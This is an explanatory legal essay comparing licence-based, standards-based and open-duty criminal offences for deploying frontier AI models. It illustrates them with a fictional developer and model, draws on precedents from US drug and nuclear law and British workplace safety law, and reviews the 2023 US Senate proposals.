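# Licence-based and standards-based criminal offences for deploying AI models

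## What are the two ways of writing the offence?

A legislature can criminalise deploying an unsafe AI model in two main ways. A licence-based offence punishes anyone who deploys a model without a required licence, whether or not the model is dangerous. A standards-based offence requires no prior permission but punishes anyone who deploys a model in breach of published safety standards. Both forms are old, and drug and nuclear law contain examples of each.

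Deploying a model means making it available to other people, whether in an app, through a paid connection to other companies' software, or as files that anyone can download. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on such models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plans for managing risk) and incident reporting. They mainly require developers to plan and disclose, whereas a crime of unsafe deployment would apply to the release itself.

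### Two model clauses

Here are the two offences in their barest form. Both clauses are invented, and a real statute would need several pages for either.

| Licence-based clause | Standards-based clause |
|---|---|
| A person who deploys a covered model that the Regulator has not licensed commits an offence. | A person who deploys a covered model that does not meet a standard listed in the Schedule commits an offence. |

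The Schedule is a list at the back of the statute. The clauses share two definitions. A "covered model" is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. To "deploy" a model is to make it available, or keep it available, to anyone outside the developer's own organisation. (A legislature that also worried about what developers do with models internally would need a wider verb.)

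Suppose a company called Tarnbrook trains a model called Heron, which is over the threshold, and opens it to paying customers on 2 March. The Schedule lists one standard, the Pathogen Standard, which tests a model with 1,000 requests for help in making a biological weapon. A model meets the standard if it gives usable help on no more than 10 of them. Tarnbrook, Heron and the standard are all fictional.

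Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, the things a prosecutor has to prove. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Fault elements* explains that Australia's Criminal Code sorts the physical elements into conduct, circumstances and results. In both clauses, the conduct is deploying a covered model. The circumstance that makes this a crime is the missing licence in one clause and the unmet standard in the other. Neither clause has a result element, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Tarnbrook could commit either offence on the morning of 2 March, before any customer uses the model.

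In a statute, "a person" normally includes a company, so Tarnbrook itself could stand trial. So could a cloud provider that offers Heron to its own customers, because it also makes the model available. It is less clear whether the offence covers Tarnbrook's chief executive, and most legislatures would add express words if they wanted to reach individual managers. The licence-based clause also doesn't define what counts as the same model. A real licensing statute would have to specify whether the February licence still covers Heron if Tarnbrook retrains it in May.

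The two clauses differ most in who judges whether Heron is safe enough, and when. Under the licence-based clause, the Regulator assesses Heron itself before release, and a court that later tries Tarnbrook only has to find out whether a licence existed. Under the standards-based clause, the people who wrote the Pathogen Standard decided in general terms what counts as safe enough, without seeing Heron. Tarnbrook, which wants to sell Heron, then runs the test and makes the first judgement about whether this particular model passes. If prosecutors disagree, a court decides after the release.

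### Four cases

Heron may be safe or unsafe, and it may or may not have a licence. The table shows where Tarnbrook stands in each combination.

| | The Regulator has licensed Heron | The Regulator has not licensed Heron |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron is safe** | No crime under either clause | Crime under the licence-based clause only |
| **Heron is unsafe** | Possibly a crime under the standards-based clause; none under the licence-based clause | Crime under the licence-based clause, and possibly under the standards-based clause too |

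In the safe, unlicensed release, Heron gives usable help on 6 requests out of 1,000, well inside the limit, and is otherwise harmless. Tarnbrook is still guilty under the licence-based clause, and proving that Heron is safe is no defence.

A licence-based offence can look like punishment for missing paperwork, and courts have sometimes seen it that way. In *District of Columbia v. Clawans* (1937), the US Supreme Court called the moral quality of dealing in second-hand goods without a licence "relatively inoffensive", though the penalty was ninety days in jail. But a licensing system only works if people apply to it. The Court made this point about regulatory crimes in general in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), saying that whatever the offender intended, the breach "impairs the efficiency of controls" that society depends on. A developer that skips the Regulator has taken a decision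 that the legislature gave to the Regulator, even if the developer turns out to be right about its model.

The opposite problem is a release that is licensed but unsafe. Suppose the Regulator's examiners test Heron in February and pass it, but in April users find a way to phrase requests that gets usable help with pathogens. Tarnbrook commits no crime under the licence-based clause, because it has its licence.

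Whether it commits one under the standards-based clause depends on what the standard measures. If the 1,000 requests include phrasings of that sort and Heron helps with 240 of them, it fails. But suppose the danger is a different one, and Heron proves very good at breaking into hospital networks. The Schedule has nothing on hacking, so the release is no crime under that clause either. Every gap in the list is a gap in the offence. The reverse error is possible too, since a badly designed test could fail a harmless model and make a criminal of its developer. (Whether a licence should protect Tarnbrook against a charge under the standards-based clause is a question only for a legislature that enacts both.)

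### A published standard and an open safety duty

People often confuse a safety standard with an open safety duty, which is a general duty to take suitable or reasonable measures. A court decides afterwards what that duty required. One example is the "duty of care" that US Senate negotiators wanted to place on AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

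Road traffic law has versions of all these offences. Driving without a licence is a licence-based offence. Speeding is a standards-based one, because the limit is a number on a sign. Careless driving is the breach of an open duty. In a speeding case that reached the Court of Appeal of Quebec, the driver blamed a faulty speedometer, and the trial judge considered and rejected that defence. Speeding trials are usually about questions like that one. Nobody has to argue about what speed a sensible driver would have chosen, though that may be the whole dispute in a careless driving trial.

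If Heron were under an open duty, the trial would change in the same way. The prosecution would call an expert who thinks a careful developer would have tried 5,000 requests in six languages, and the defence would call another who replies that no company was doing so in March. The court would decide between them, and Tarnbrook could not have looked up the answer before release. However, the open duty can reach the hospital hacking that the Schedule left out. An open duty therefore covers more conduct but gives developers less notice of what the law requires, and notice matters more when the penalty is criminal.

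Publication alone does not make a document a standard in this sense. A document on the Schedule might be public and official but require "adequate testing for biological misuse", leaving a court to decide afterwards what "adequate" meant. A better check is whether a competent engineer at Tarnbrook, given the document and the model, could tell before 2 March whether Heron complied.

### How a standard becomes part of the law

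Few legislatures would write out 1,000 test questions in a statute. Most would instead name the document that contains them, a technique lawyers call incorporation by reference. The outside text then binds people as if the statute had reproduced it. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) recommends the technique to US agencies because it saves money and lets them rely on standards that outside bodies have already agreed.

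The reference can be static or dynamic. *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2* (Kirkby, 2013), written for Canada's parliament, explains that a static reference incorporates the document as it stood on a fixed date, so later changes have no legal effect until someone amends the law. A dynamic reference automatically incorporates every later amendment.

The choice could decide whether Tarnbrook is guilty. Suppose the body behind the Pathogen Standard revises it in June and lowers the limit from 10 requests to 5. Heron helps with 6. If the Schedule has a static reference, the limit of 10 still applies. If the reference is dynamic, Tarnbrook commits an offence if Heron is still on sale when the revision takes effect, even though the company has not changed the model.

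AI tests go out of date quickly, which is a strong argument for dynamic references. The main argument against them, which Kirkby reports a Canadian parliamentary committee made, is that they give rule-making power to whoever edits the outside document. The committee held that regulators may give away this power only with clear authority from parliament. The government disagreed that a dynamic reference always gives it away. The committee's worry seems stronger for criminal rules, since a vote in a private standards body could then create a new crime. The committee also pointed out that readers may struggle to find out which version of the document is in force.

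For US federal regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) allows only static references, which cover the approved edition but not later revisions. Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* (2015) permits both static references and references that include later revisions, with tighter limits on documents that the regulator itself produces. It also bars courts from finding anyone guilty over an incorporated document unless that document was accessible at the time, either generally or to that person.

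That safeguard would matter for a test like the Pathogen Standard. If the 1,000 requests were public, developers could train their models to give passing answers to those requests only, and people trying to make weapons could learn from them what to study. Both risks are reasons to keep the test secret. The Canadian wording appears to allow the test to be shown to Tarnbrook in confidence, but Tarnbrook could not be convicted on the basis of a test it had no way to see.

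### What the accused has to have known

Neither model clause mentions Tarnbrook's state of mind. Mens rea is the mental state, such as intent or knowledge, that a crime requires. Strict liability means guilt without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence.

A crime normally requires mens rea, or a guilty mind. In Morissette v. United States, a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them, believing the government had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was no defence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had always required a guilty mind, and Congress did not remove that requirement by leaving it out of the statute.

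The Court also described an exception, the public welfare offence. These regulatory crimes protect health or safety, and they arose with factories, traffic, crowded tenements and the mass sale of food and drugs. Early examples punished people who unknowingly sold adulterated milk. Such crimes typically consist of neglect, create a danger without necessarily causing harm, carry small penalties and do little damage to a person's reputation. The Court declined to define them exactly.

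Unsafe deployment fits part of that description, because it creates danger that the developer is well placed to prevent. It may not fit the requirement of a small penalty, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Staples v. United States* (1994) suggests. Staples said he did not know that his rifle had been altered to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not mention knowledge. The Court required the prosecution to prove that he knew what his rifle could do. It accepted that people who handle obviously dangerous things, such as hand grenades, should expect strict regulation, but it distinguished guns because Americans had long owned them lawfully. Lawyers could argue over whether a frontier model is more like a grenade or a rifle. If either model clause carried a ten-year sentence and did not mention knowledge, a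 US court would probably not treat it as creating strict liability.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), where a city's refuse contractor had piled waste beside a creek and polluted the water. The court held that the prosecution normally need not prove mens rea for a public welfare offence, but that the accused can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care (the due diligence defence). Canadian lawyers call offences that do not allow this defence "absolute liability" offences, and a legislature must make clear that it intends to create one. If Tarnbrook had paid an outside laboratory to run the pathogen test and the laboratory had botched it, the defence would depend on how carefully Tarnbrook had chosen and supervised the laboratory.

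If an offence doesn't specify a mental element, Australia's Criminal Code supplies one by default. The prosecution would have to prove that Tarnbrook meant to deploy Heron and was at least reckless about the missing licence or the unmet standard, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk and had no justification for taking it. Parliament can expressly impose strict liability instead, and the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Conclusions* accept it for the protection of public health and safety. But in 2002 a Senate committee recommended limiting it to offences without imprisonment and with fines of at most A$6,600 for a person and A$33,000 for a company, an insignificant sum for any company that can afford to train Heron.

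Federal policy in the United States has also moved against strict liability. President Trump's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and directs agencies to state a mental element for each part of any new regulation that carries criminal penalties. This policy is more likely to affect a standards-based offence than a bare licence requirement in a statute, because an agency would probably set the standards by regulation. However, the order exempts regulations related to national security, and the government could well argue that the exemption covers a rule about biological weapons.

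## How do existing crimes of each kind work?

In the United States, selling a new medicine that the government has not approved is a crime, and selling any medicine that fails to meet certain quality rules is a separate crime. Both offences are in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and carry the same basic penalty, so a licence-based offence can be compared unusually directly with a standards-based one. Nuclear law and British workplace safety law offer two other models, which differ sharply over what the accused must have known.

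### Two offences in drug law

Section 331 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code (Food and Drugs) is a long list of prohibited acts, many of which make sense only when read with other sections. To prosecute either kind of crime, the government has to combine three provisions.

| | Unapproved drug | Drug made in breach of manufacturing rules |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule** | Section 355(a): nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an approved application | Section 351(a)(2)(B): a drug is "adulterated" if its maker does not follow current good manufacturing practice |
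| **The prohibition** | Section 331(d): shipping an article in violation of section 355 | Section 331(a): shipping an adulterated or misbranded drug |
| **The penalty** | Section 333(a)(1) | Section 333(a)(1) |

The unapproved-drug offence is licence-based. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug, and a company that ships it without approval commits the offence even if the drug works perfectly.

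Even so, a trial over a missing approval can involve a scientific dispute, because section 355 covers only a "new drug". The Act defines this, roughly, as a drug that qualified experts do not generally recognise as safe and effective for the use on its label. A company selling an old remedy can therefore argue that it never needed approval, and both sides may call experts. A threshold of 10^26 operations avoids that dispute, but it is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is.

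The manufacturing offence is standards-based, and the standard applies to how the drug is made. If the maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice, the drug counts as adulterated even if it is pure and of the right strength. FDA regulations set out the details. Some are fairly specific, such as the requirement to test each batch for identity and strength before release. Others use the language of an open safety duty, requiring an "adequate" number of qualified staff or a building of "suitable" size. Because the practice must be "current", the standard changes over time, and a method that was acceptable when the factory opened may no longer be acceptable.

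An AI statute could copy this by making it a crime to release a model without running certain tests, whatever the results would have been. Tarnbrook would then be guilty if it skipped the pathogen test, even if Heron would have passed. The objection that an offence can convict the developer of a harmless model is usually raised against licensing, but it also applies to a standards-based offence if the standards cover the developer's process. In both cases, the justification is roughly that nobody can rely on a product being safe until somebody has checked it.

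Under section 333(a)(1) of the U.S. Code, any person who violates section 331 faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A later sentencing statute raised the maximum fine to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. The provision contains no mental element, so the government does not have to prove that the seller knew the drug was unapproved or adulterated, or was even careless.

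Congress made the basic crime easy to prove, but heavier penalties are generally much harder to obtain because they mostly depend on the offender's state of mind. If the offender intended to defraud or mislead, the crime becomes a felony and the maximum rises to three years and $10,000. The same maximum applies to a second offence, regardless of intent. The Act's longest sentence, twenty years, applies to anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug in a way that is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. That provision covers only certain kinds of adulteration, and neither a breach of manufacturing practice nor a missing approval is enough to trigger it.

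The Act protects a seller who received the drug in good faith from the misdemeanour penalties if the seller produces a signed guaranty from a supplier in the United States. For the adulteration offence, the guaranty must state that the drug is not adulterated or misbranded. For the approval offence, it must state that section 355 does not bar the drug from sale. The Act also prohibits giving a false guaranty.

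This defence could work well for the cloud provider that offers Heron to its own customers. The provider has no practical way to audit how Tarnbrook trained the model, but it can demand a signed statement that Heron has a licence or meets the Pathogen Standard, and Tarnbrook would be liable if the statement were false. The defence would not help Tarnbrook, which has no supplier to vouch for the model. Section 333 also does not give manufacturers a general due diligence defence like the Canadian one.

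### Dotterweich and the two bottles

The leading case on the misdemeanour arose from two bottles of pills. Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and posted them to doctors. Dotterweich was its president and general manager. In *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co., Inc*, Judge Swan (1942) described the two shipments that led to the charges.

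The company sent the first bottle in October 1939. Its label read "Cascara Compound (Hinkle)" and listed the ingredients, including strychnine. But the National Formulary, an official book of drug recipes, had dropped strychnine from the Hinkle recipe in an edition dated 1 January 1939. The government charged the company and Dotterweich with misbranding, on the theory that buyers would take the name to mean the new recipe. The second bottle, sent in January 1940, held digitalis tablets that were less than half as strong as the label claimed. For that shipment, the government brought one count of misbranding and one of adulteration.

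Both bottles raise problems that could recur in an AI prosecution. The first label would have matched the official formula in December 1938, and it became criminal because someone else revised the book containing that formula, as can happen under a dynamic reference. The second bottle raised a problem of timing. Government chemists did not test the tablets until March, and digitalis can weaken in poor storage, so the prosecution needed evidence that the bottle had been stored properly. If prosecutors tested Heron in June, after Tarnbrook had retrained it, they would have to show how the earlier version behaved on 2 March.

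Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment. He had only given his staff a general instruction to fill doctors' orders. The jury convicted him on all three counts but, for unexplained reasons, could not agree on a verdict for the company. The trial court fined him $500 on each count, suspended payment on two of them and added sixty days' probation.

The appeal court overturned the conviction. Most of its judges thought that only the drug dealer, in this case the company, could commit the offence. They saw nothing in the statute to separate a general manager from a shipping clerk, and they did not believe that Congress meant to make criminals of innocent clerks. (Swan wrote the court's opinion but disagreed with this part of it. He was content to leave the clerks to the good sense of prosecutors and juries.)

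The US Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that penalties in laws of this kind are a means of regulation and do not require the usual "awareness of some wrongdoing". The burden can fall on a person who is "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He accepted that this could be hard on individuals, but reasoned that the hardship had to fall somewhere, and that Congress had chosen to place it on people who could at least find out about the rules rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

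Frankfurter also worried about companies that treat fines as a business expense. A committee of the House of Representatives had complained that some manufacturers saw the old penalties as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". He reasoned that this problem would return if companies alone could be guilty. The same concern clearly applies to AI developers, whose revenues would make most fixed fines trivial.

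The Court held that the offence reaches everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful shipment, but left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees those are. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that a court should not extend a crime to company officers unless the legislature has plainly said so. Judging by Dotterweich, an American court might convict Tarnbrook's chief executive even if an AI offence mentions only "a person", as the two model clauses do.

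### Park and the warehouse

The Court returned to the subject three decades later in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain. Late in 1971, FDA inspectors spent twelve days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found vermin and insanitary conditions. The FDA wrote to Park, but the problem continued. The prosecution came under section 331(k), which covers acts that leave goods adulterated while a business holds them for sale.

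Park argued that he ran a large company and had delegated sanitation to others. But according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, he knew of earlier insanitary conditions at the Philadelphia warehouse. He also conceded that largely the same employees were responsible for sanitation in both cities and that, as president, he was responsible for whatever happened in the company. The trial judge told the jury that Park need not have taken part personally but must have had "a responsible relationship to the issue". The jury convicted him, but an appeal court reversed the conviction because it required proof of some wrongful act.

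The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by six votes to three. The prosecution has to show that the manager's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so, but not that he knew of the violation. A manager who was powerless to prevent or correct it has a defence.

A job title alone does not make someone responsible, so the rule is a little less strict than people sometimes suggest. Suppose Tarnbrook's chief executive could have delayed Heron's release but left the decision to the evaluation team. Under the reasoning in Park, she would probably be responsible if the model failed the standard. A board member with no authority over releases would be much less likely to be responsible. So would an executive who tried and failed to stop the release, provided that she had no power to stop it.

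### Does the same rule cover a missing approval?

The two best-known cases for convicting people under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without proof of a guilty mind, *United States v. Dotterweich* and *United States v. Park*, are precedents for standards-based offences. Dotterweich's company sold weak and misleadingly labelled drugs, and Park's kept food in a dirty warehouse. Neither case was about a missing approval, so someone arguing for strict liability in an AI licensing law would need a further argument to rely on them.

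Within drug law, that step is fairly short. Section 333(a)(1) applies to any violation of section 331 and treats adulterated and unapproved drugs alike. The guaranty defence also supports this step, because it protects people who sell an unapproved drug in good faith, and they would hardly need protection if the crime required knowledge. Frankfurter also relied on *United States v. Balint* (1922), where the accused had sold narcotics without a legally required order form. That case is closer to a missing permission than either of the others.

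It is less certain whether the reasoning carries over to AI. Arguably it should carry over easily, because a company can check in a minute whether it has a licence, but may struggle to know whether every tablet, or every answer from a model, meets a standard. Punishing honest mistakes about the licence therefore seems less harsh. But Dotterweich also rests on danger to the public, and a safe model without a licence poses little direct danger. Supporters of licensing could probably better rely on the point in Morissette that skipping the regulator damages the system of control itself. However, both cases involved a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, so they give little support to strict liability for an offence with a ten-year sentence.

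Prosecutors use these offences sparingly. TRAC's *Prohibited acts*, a page of federal court statistics, lists 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions under section 331 in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to May. (Convictions can exceed prosecutions because some cases began in earlier years.) These figures cover food, medical devices and cosmetics as well as drugs. The total is very small for industries of that size, so most compliance must come from other pressures, such as inspections, the approval process and the fear of being one of the few prosecuted.

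### The nuclear model

Section 2131 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to manufacture, acquire, possess, use, import or export a nuclear "utilization" or "production" facility except "under and in accordance with" a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Power reactors are the most familiar example of these facilities.

Two features of that sentence would matter in an AI statute. The first is its list of verbs. An AI law with the same list would require Tarnbrook to hold a licence before it made or possessed Heron, long before any customer saw the model, and would also cover purely internal use.

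The phrase "in accordance with" is also important. An operator violates section 2131 by running a reactor outside the terms of its licence as well as by running one with no licence at all. The NRC can therefore put detailed safety requirements into the licence and have the licensing offence stand behind them. A licence for Heron could work in the same way. It could require Tarnbrook to return for a new assessment after any significant retraining, and a release of the May version without one would then breach the licence. (Environmental permits and UK financial authorisation are other licensing systems with criminal penalties.)

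Under section 2272 of the U.S. Code, violating the licensing requirement in section 2131 is a crime only if the person does so "willfully." Attempting or conspiring to violate it is also a crime. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, or life imprisonment if the offender intended to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. Congress set the current ten-year limit in 1969, when it doubled the previous maximum and removed the death penalty for offenders with such intent.

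The offence for breaking nuclear safety rules also requires wilfulness. Section 2273 of the U.S. Code punishes wilful violations of various regulations and orders with up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The NRC's *Criminal penalties*, part of its rules for products that contain radioactive material, repeats that criminal sanctions are for wilful violations. So nuclear law has both a licence-based and a standards-based offence, and neither is a strict liability crime.

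Individual managers also get more protection than they do in drug law. A separate part of section 2273 covers directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply parts for them. The prosecution must prove that the individual acted "knowingly and willfully", and that the violation seriously impaired an important component, such as the reactor's shutdown system, or could have done so if undetected. Park would have been much harder to convict under that wording, because the government would have needed evidence of what he knew and intended.

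Under the Atomic Energy Act, an honest mistake can still lead to a civil fine. Section 2282, in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, applies to any person who violates a licensing provision or a term of a licence, and it does not mention wilfulness. A reactor operator can therefore face a civil fine for misreading a licence condition, and risks prison for deliberately ignoring it.

Nuclear law is therefore a good precedent for requiring a licence, but not for strict criminal liability. Congress also avoided a dispute like the one in Staples by writing the mental element into the statute.

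A wilfulness requirement usually means prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, although courts have disputed how much a person must know about a permit. If Tarnbrook never applied for a licence, proof might be easy, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model employs lawyers and would struggle to persuade a jury that it had never heard of the licensing law. Proof would be harder for the retrained Heron, because Tarnbrook might honestly believe that its February licence still covered the May version. That belief could defeat a charge of wilful violation even if it was wrong. Such cases may be more common than outright refusals to apply, which is a reason to have civil penalties as well.

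### Britain's general duty and its codes

British workplace safety law imposes a broad duty and uses published documents to spell out what it requires. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have a similar duty to other people whom their business may affect. As worded, this second duty might already apply to a British company whose AI model exposed the public to physical danger, but a court would have to decide whether it covers risks created by what users do with software.

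Section 33 of the Act makes it an offence to fail in these duties or to breach health and safety regulations, including the conditions of any licence granted under those regulations. This one section can therefore support licence-based, standards-based and open-duty crimes. Neither of these offences has a stated mental element. The drafters knew how to add one, because the same section punishes "intentionally" obstructing an inspector and making a statement that the speaker "knows to be false". The Act's table of penalties sets a maximum in the higher courts of two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both, for breach of an employer's duty or of the regulations, which is heavier than the penalty for the American drug misdemeanour.

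Under section 40, an employer accused of failing to do everything reasonably practicable has a defence if it proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975, an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable as part of their legal duty, according to Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates.

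Walker's argument applies rather well to AI developers. Tarnbrook knows which tests it considered, what they would have cost and why it chose not to run them, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct all this from outside. But Tarnbrook would then have to prove its innocence on the hardest question in the trial, and it might be convicted even though the court was unsure whether a careful company would have done more.

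The Act's approved codes of practice make that question easier to answer. A code gives practical guidance on how to meet a duty or regulation. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can write one itself or approve somebody else's. Under sections 16 and 17 of the Act, it needs a government minister's consent and must consult other public bodies first. It must then publish a notice identifying the code and the date its approval takes effect.

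Breaking a code is not a crime in itself. But if the prosecution proves that a company did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter that part covers as proved against the company, unless the company satisfies the court that it complied with the law another way.

Suppose that Tarnbrook owed an open safety duty for Heron and that the Pathogen Standard were an approved code under it. Heron gives usable help on 14 of the 1,000 requests, four more than the code allows. That result alone would make Tarnbrook guilty under the standards-based clause. Under the British system, Tarnbrook could still try to show that Heron was safe enough, perhaps because it let only vetted laboratories use the model. The court would acquit Tarnbrook if it accepted this argument. Otherwise, the failed test would establish that Heron was not safe enough.

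This arrangement reduces two weaknesses of the bare standards-based clause. A careful developer that fails a badly designed test can prove its case by other means, and the general duty still covers dangers that the code misses. However, a developer that departs from the code will not know until the trial whether its alternative was good enough.

Companies that do follow a code get considerable reassurance, though more from the documents accompanying the Act than from the Act itself. Section 17 specifies what happens when a company ignores a code, but does not expressly make compliance a defence. However, in *Management of health and safety at work*, an older approved code, the Health and Safety Commission told employers that following the code's advice would be enough to comply with the law on the matters it covered, though they were free to use other methods. In practice, that comes close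 to a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from liability.

Under the Act, a reference to an approved code means the current version, but a revision counts only after the Executive has approved it, with the same consultation and ministerial consent as the original code. Codes can therefore be updated without letting an outside body change the law by itself, which was the Canadian committee's main worry about dynamic references. Regulations made under the Act can go further and refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time".

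British law is more lenient towards individual managers than the American test in Park. The law firm Brabners explains in *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok* that a director is liable if the company committed the offence with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. It notes that this can be hard to prove against a director who had no direct knowledge or control. The American test is whether the manager had the power to prevent the violation and failed to use it, while a British prosecutor needs evidence that the particular director knew about the problem or neglected part of the job.

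The table lists the main offences. For each one, a court can impose both prison and a fine. The dollar amounts come from the offence provisions, but general sentencing law now allows larger fines.

| Offence | Trigger | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unapproved drug (US)** | Shipping a new drug without FDA approval | None for the misdemeanour | 1 year or $1,000; 3 years or $10,000 for a repeat offence or intent to defraud or mislead | Supplier's guaranty (misdemeanour only); manager was powerless |
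| **Adulterated drug (US)** | Shipping a drug that is substandard or made in breach of manufacturing practice | None for the misdemeanour | As above; 20 years or $1 million for some knowing and dangerous adulteration | Supplier's guaranty (misdemeanour only); manager was powerless |
| **Unlicensed nuclear facility (US)** | Making, possessing or using a facility without a licence or outside its terms | Wilful | 10 years or $10,000; life with intent to injure the US or aid a foreign nation | None specified, but an honest mistake may mean the breach was not wilful |
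| **Breach of nuclear rules (US)** | Violating certain regulations or orders | Wilful | 2 years or $5,000; 20 years or $20,000 with the same hostile intent | As for an unlicensed facility |
| **Breach of general duty (UK)** | Failing to ensure safety so far as reasonably practicable | None stated | 2 years or an unlimited fine | Accused proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable |
| **Breach of safety regulations (UK)** | Breaching a regulation, or a condition of a licence granted under one | None stated in section 33 | 2 years or an unlimited fine | Any defence in the regulation; the reasonable practicability defence where the regulation uses that test |

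## What have US lawmakers and AI developers proposed since 2023?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed both licensing and standards to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would make, Altman called for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, including specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

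Altman did not ask for a new criminal offence. The only sanction in his answer was the loss of a licence, which would not deter a developer that never applied for one. A licensing system needs a separate penalty for people who bypass it, and he did not suggest one.

His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was more cautious, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, along with "incentives for full compliance".

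The choice between registration and licensing matters because a registration rule would give the Regulator no power to refuse a release. Tarnbrook would send the Regulator a form about Heron and could then release it. Congress could still make it a crime to deploy an unregistered model, in a clause much like the licence-based one, but no official would have judged whether Heron was safe.

Altman also proposed that a broad range of experts regularly update the safety standards for registered or licensed models. Developers would have to meet these standards as a condition of their permission, much as reactor operators do.

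Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a similar plan, *Governing AI* (2023), by its president, Brad Smith. Smith also wanted a new agency to license highly capable models, but he added duties for the companies that own the computers. AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, would run only in licensed data centres, which could apply their own emergency brakes. Developers of powerful models would have to "know the cloud" they were using. In sensitive cases, the company dealing directly with customers would also have to check their identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

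Licensing data centres as well as models would make a licence-based offence easier to enforce, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. If they could lose their own licences for hosting an unlicensed model, Tarnbrook would struggle to find anywhere to run Heron. Data centre licensing would be less effective if Tarnbrook published Heron as files, because customers could then run it on their own machines. Microsoft rents out data centres on a huge scale, so it could probably absorb the cost of a licence more easily than its smaller competitors. Smith's outline doesn't specify any penalties.

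### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. They announced their own plan on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

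The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is a five-paragraph plan in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals. It covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would also run a licensing system.

To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions mostly concern the company, so if Tarnbrook had good programmes in all four areas, it might keep its licence and release Heron without any official examining the model. Licensing a company costs less than licensing each of its models, but a careful company can still release a dangerous model.

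The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and take enforcement action against those whose models caused harm. The senators also suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules. People harmed by AI could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

The framework does not make it a crime to operate without a licence. Federal courts cannot create crimes themselves (*United States v. Hudson and Goodwin*, 1812), so ignoring a licensing rule is not a federal crime unless Congress writes a criminal penalty into the statute.

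However, the plan could easily have led to criminal charges over exports, because the senators wanted export controls to limit transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully exports a controlled item without a required licence can face up to twenty years in prison. If Congress had used that Act for these controls, a Tarnbrook executive might have gone to prison for sending Heron to Beijing without a licence, but not for releasing it without one in Ohio.

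In November 2023, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced another Senate bill, closer to the standards-based design. Developers of AI systems for certain critical uses would have had to certify that their systems met federal standards. The penalties would have been civil, although the Commerce Department could also have barred deliberate offenders from deploying their systems. Neither proposal would have made unsafe or unlicensed deployment a crime.

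### Objections and replies in 2023

Hawley was sceptical of a new agency at the May hearing, though he later included one in his own framework. He said agencies are usually captured by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, replied that lawsuits would be too slow for many of the harms that worried him.

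Marcus's reply is strongest for the kind of harm the Pathogen Standard is meant to prevent. People can sue only after someone has been harmed, and Tarnbrook could not pay for the damage from an epidemic even if a court ordered it to. Hawley's approach works better for common, smaller harms, such as a breach of privacy. The framework eventually included both licensing and a right to sue. The law firm summary in Crowell's *Oversight of AI* warned that the right to sue could lead to a "spate" of cases against AI companies.

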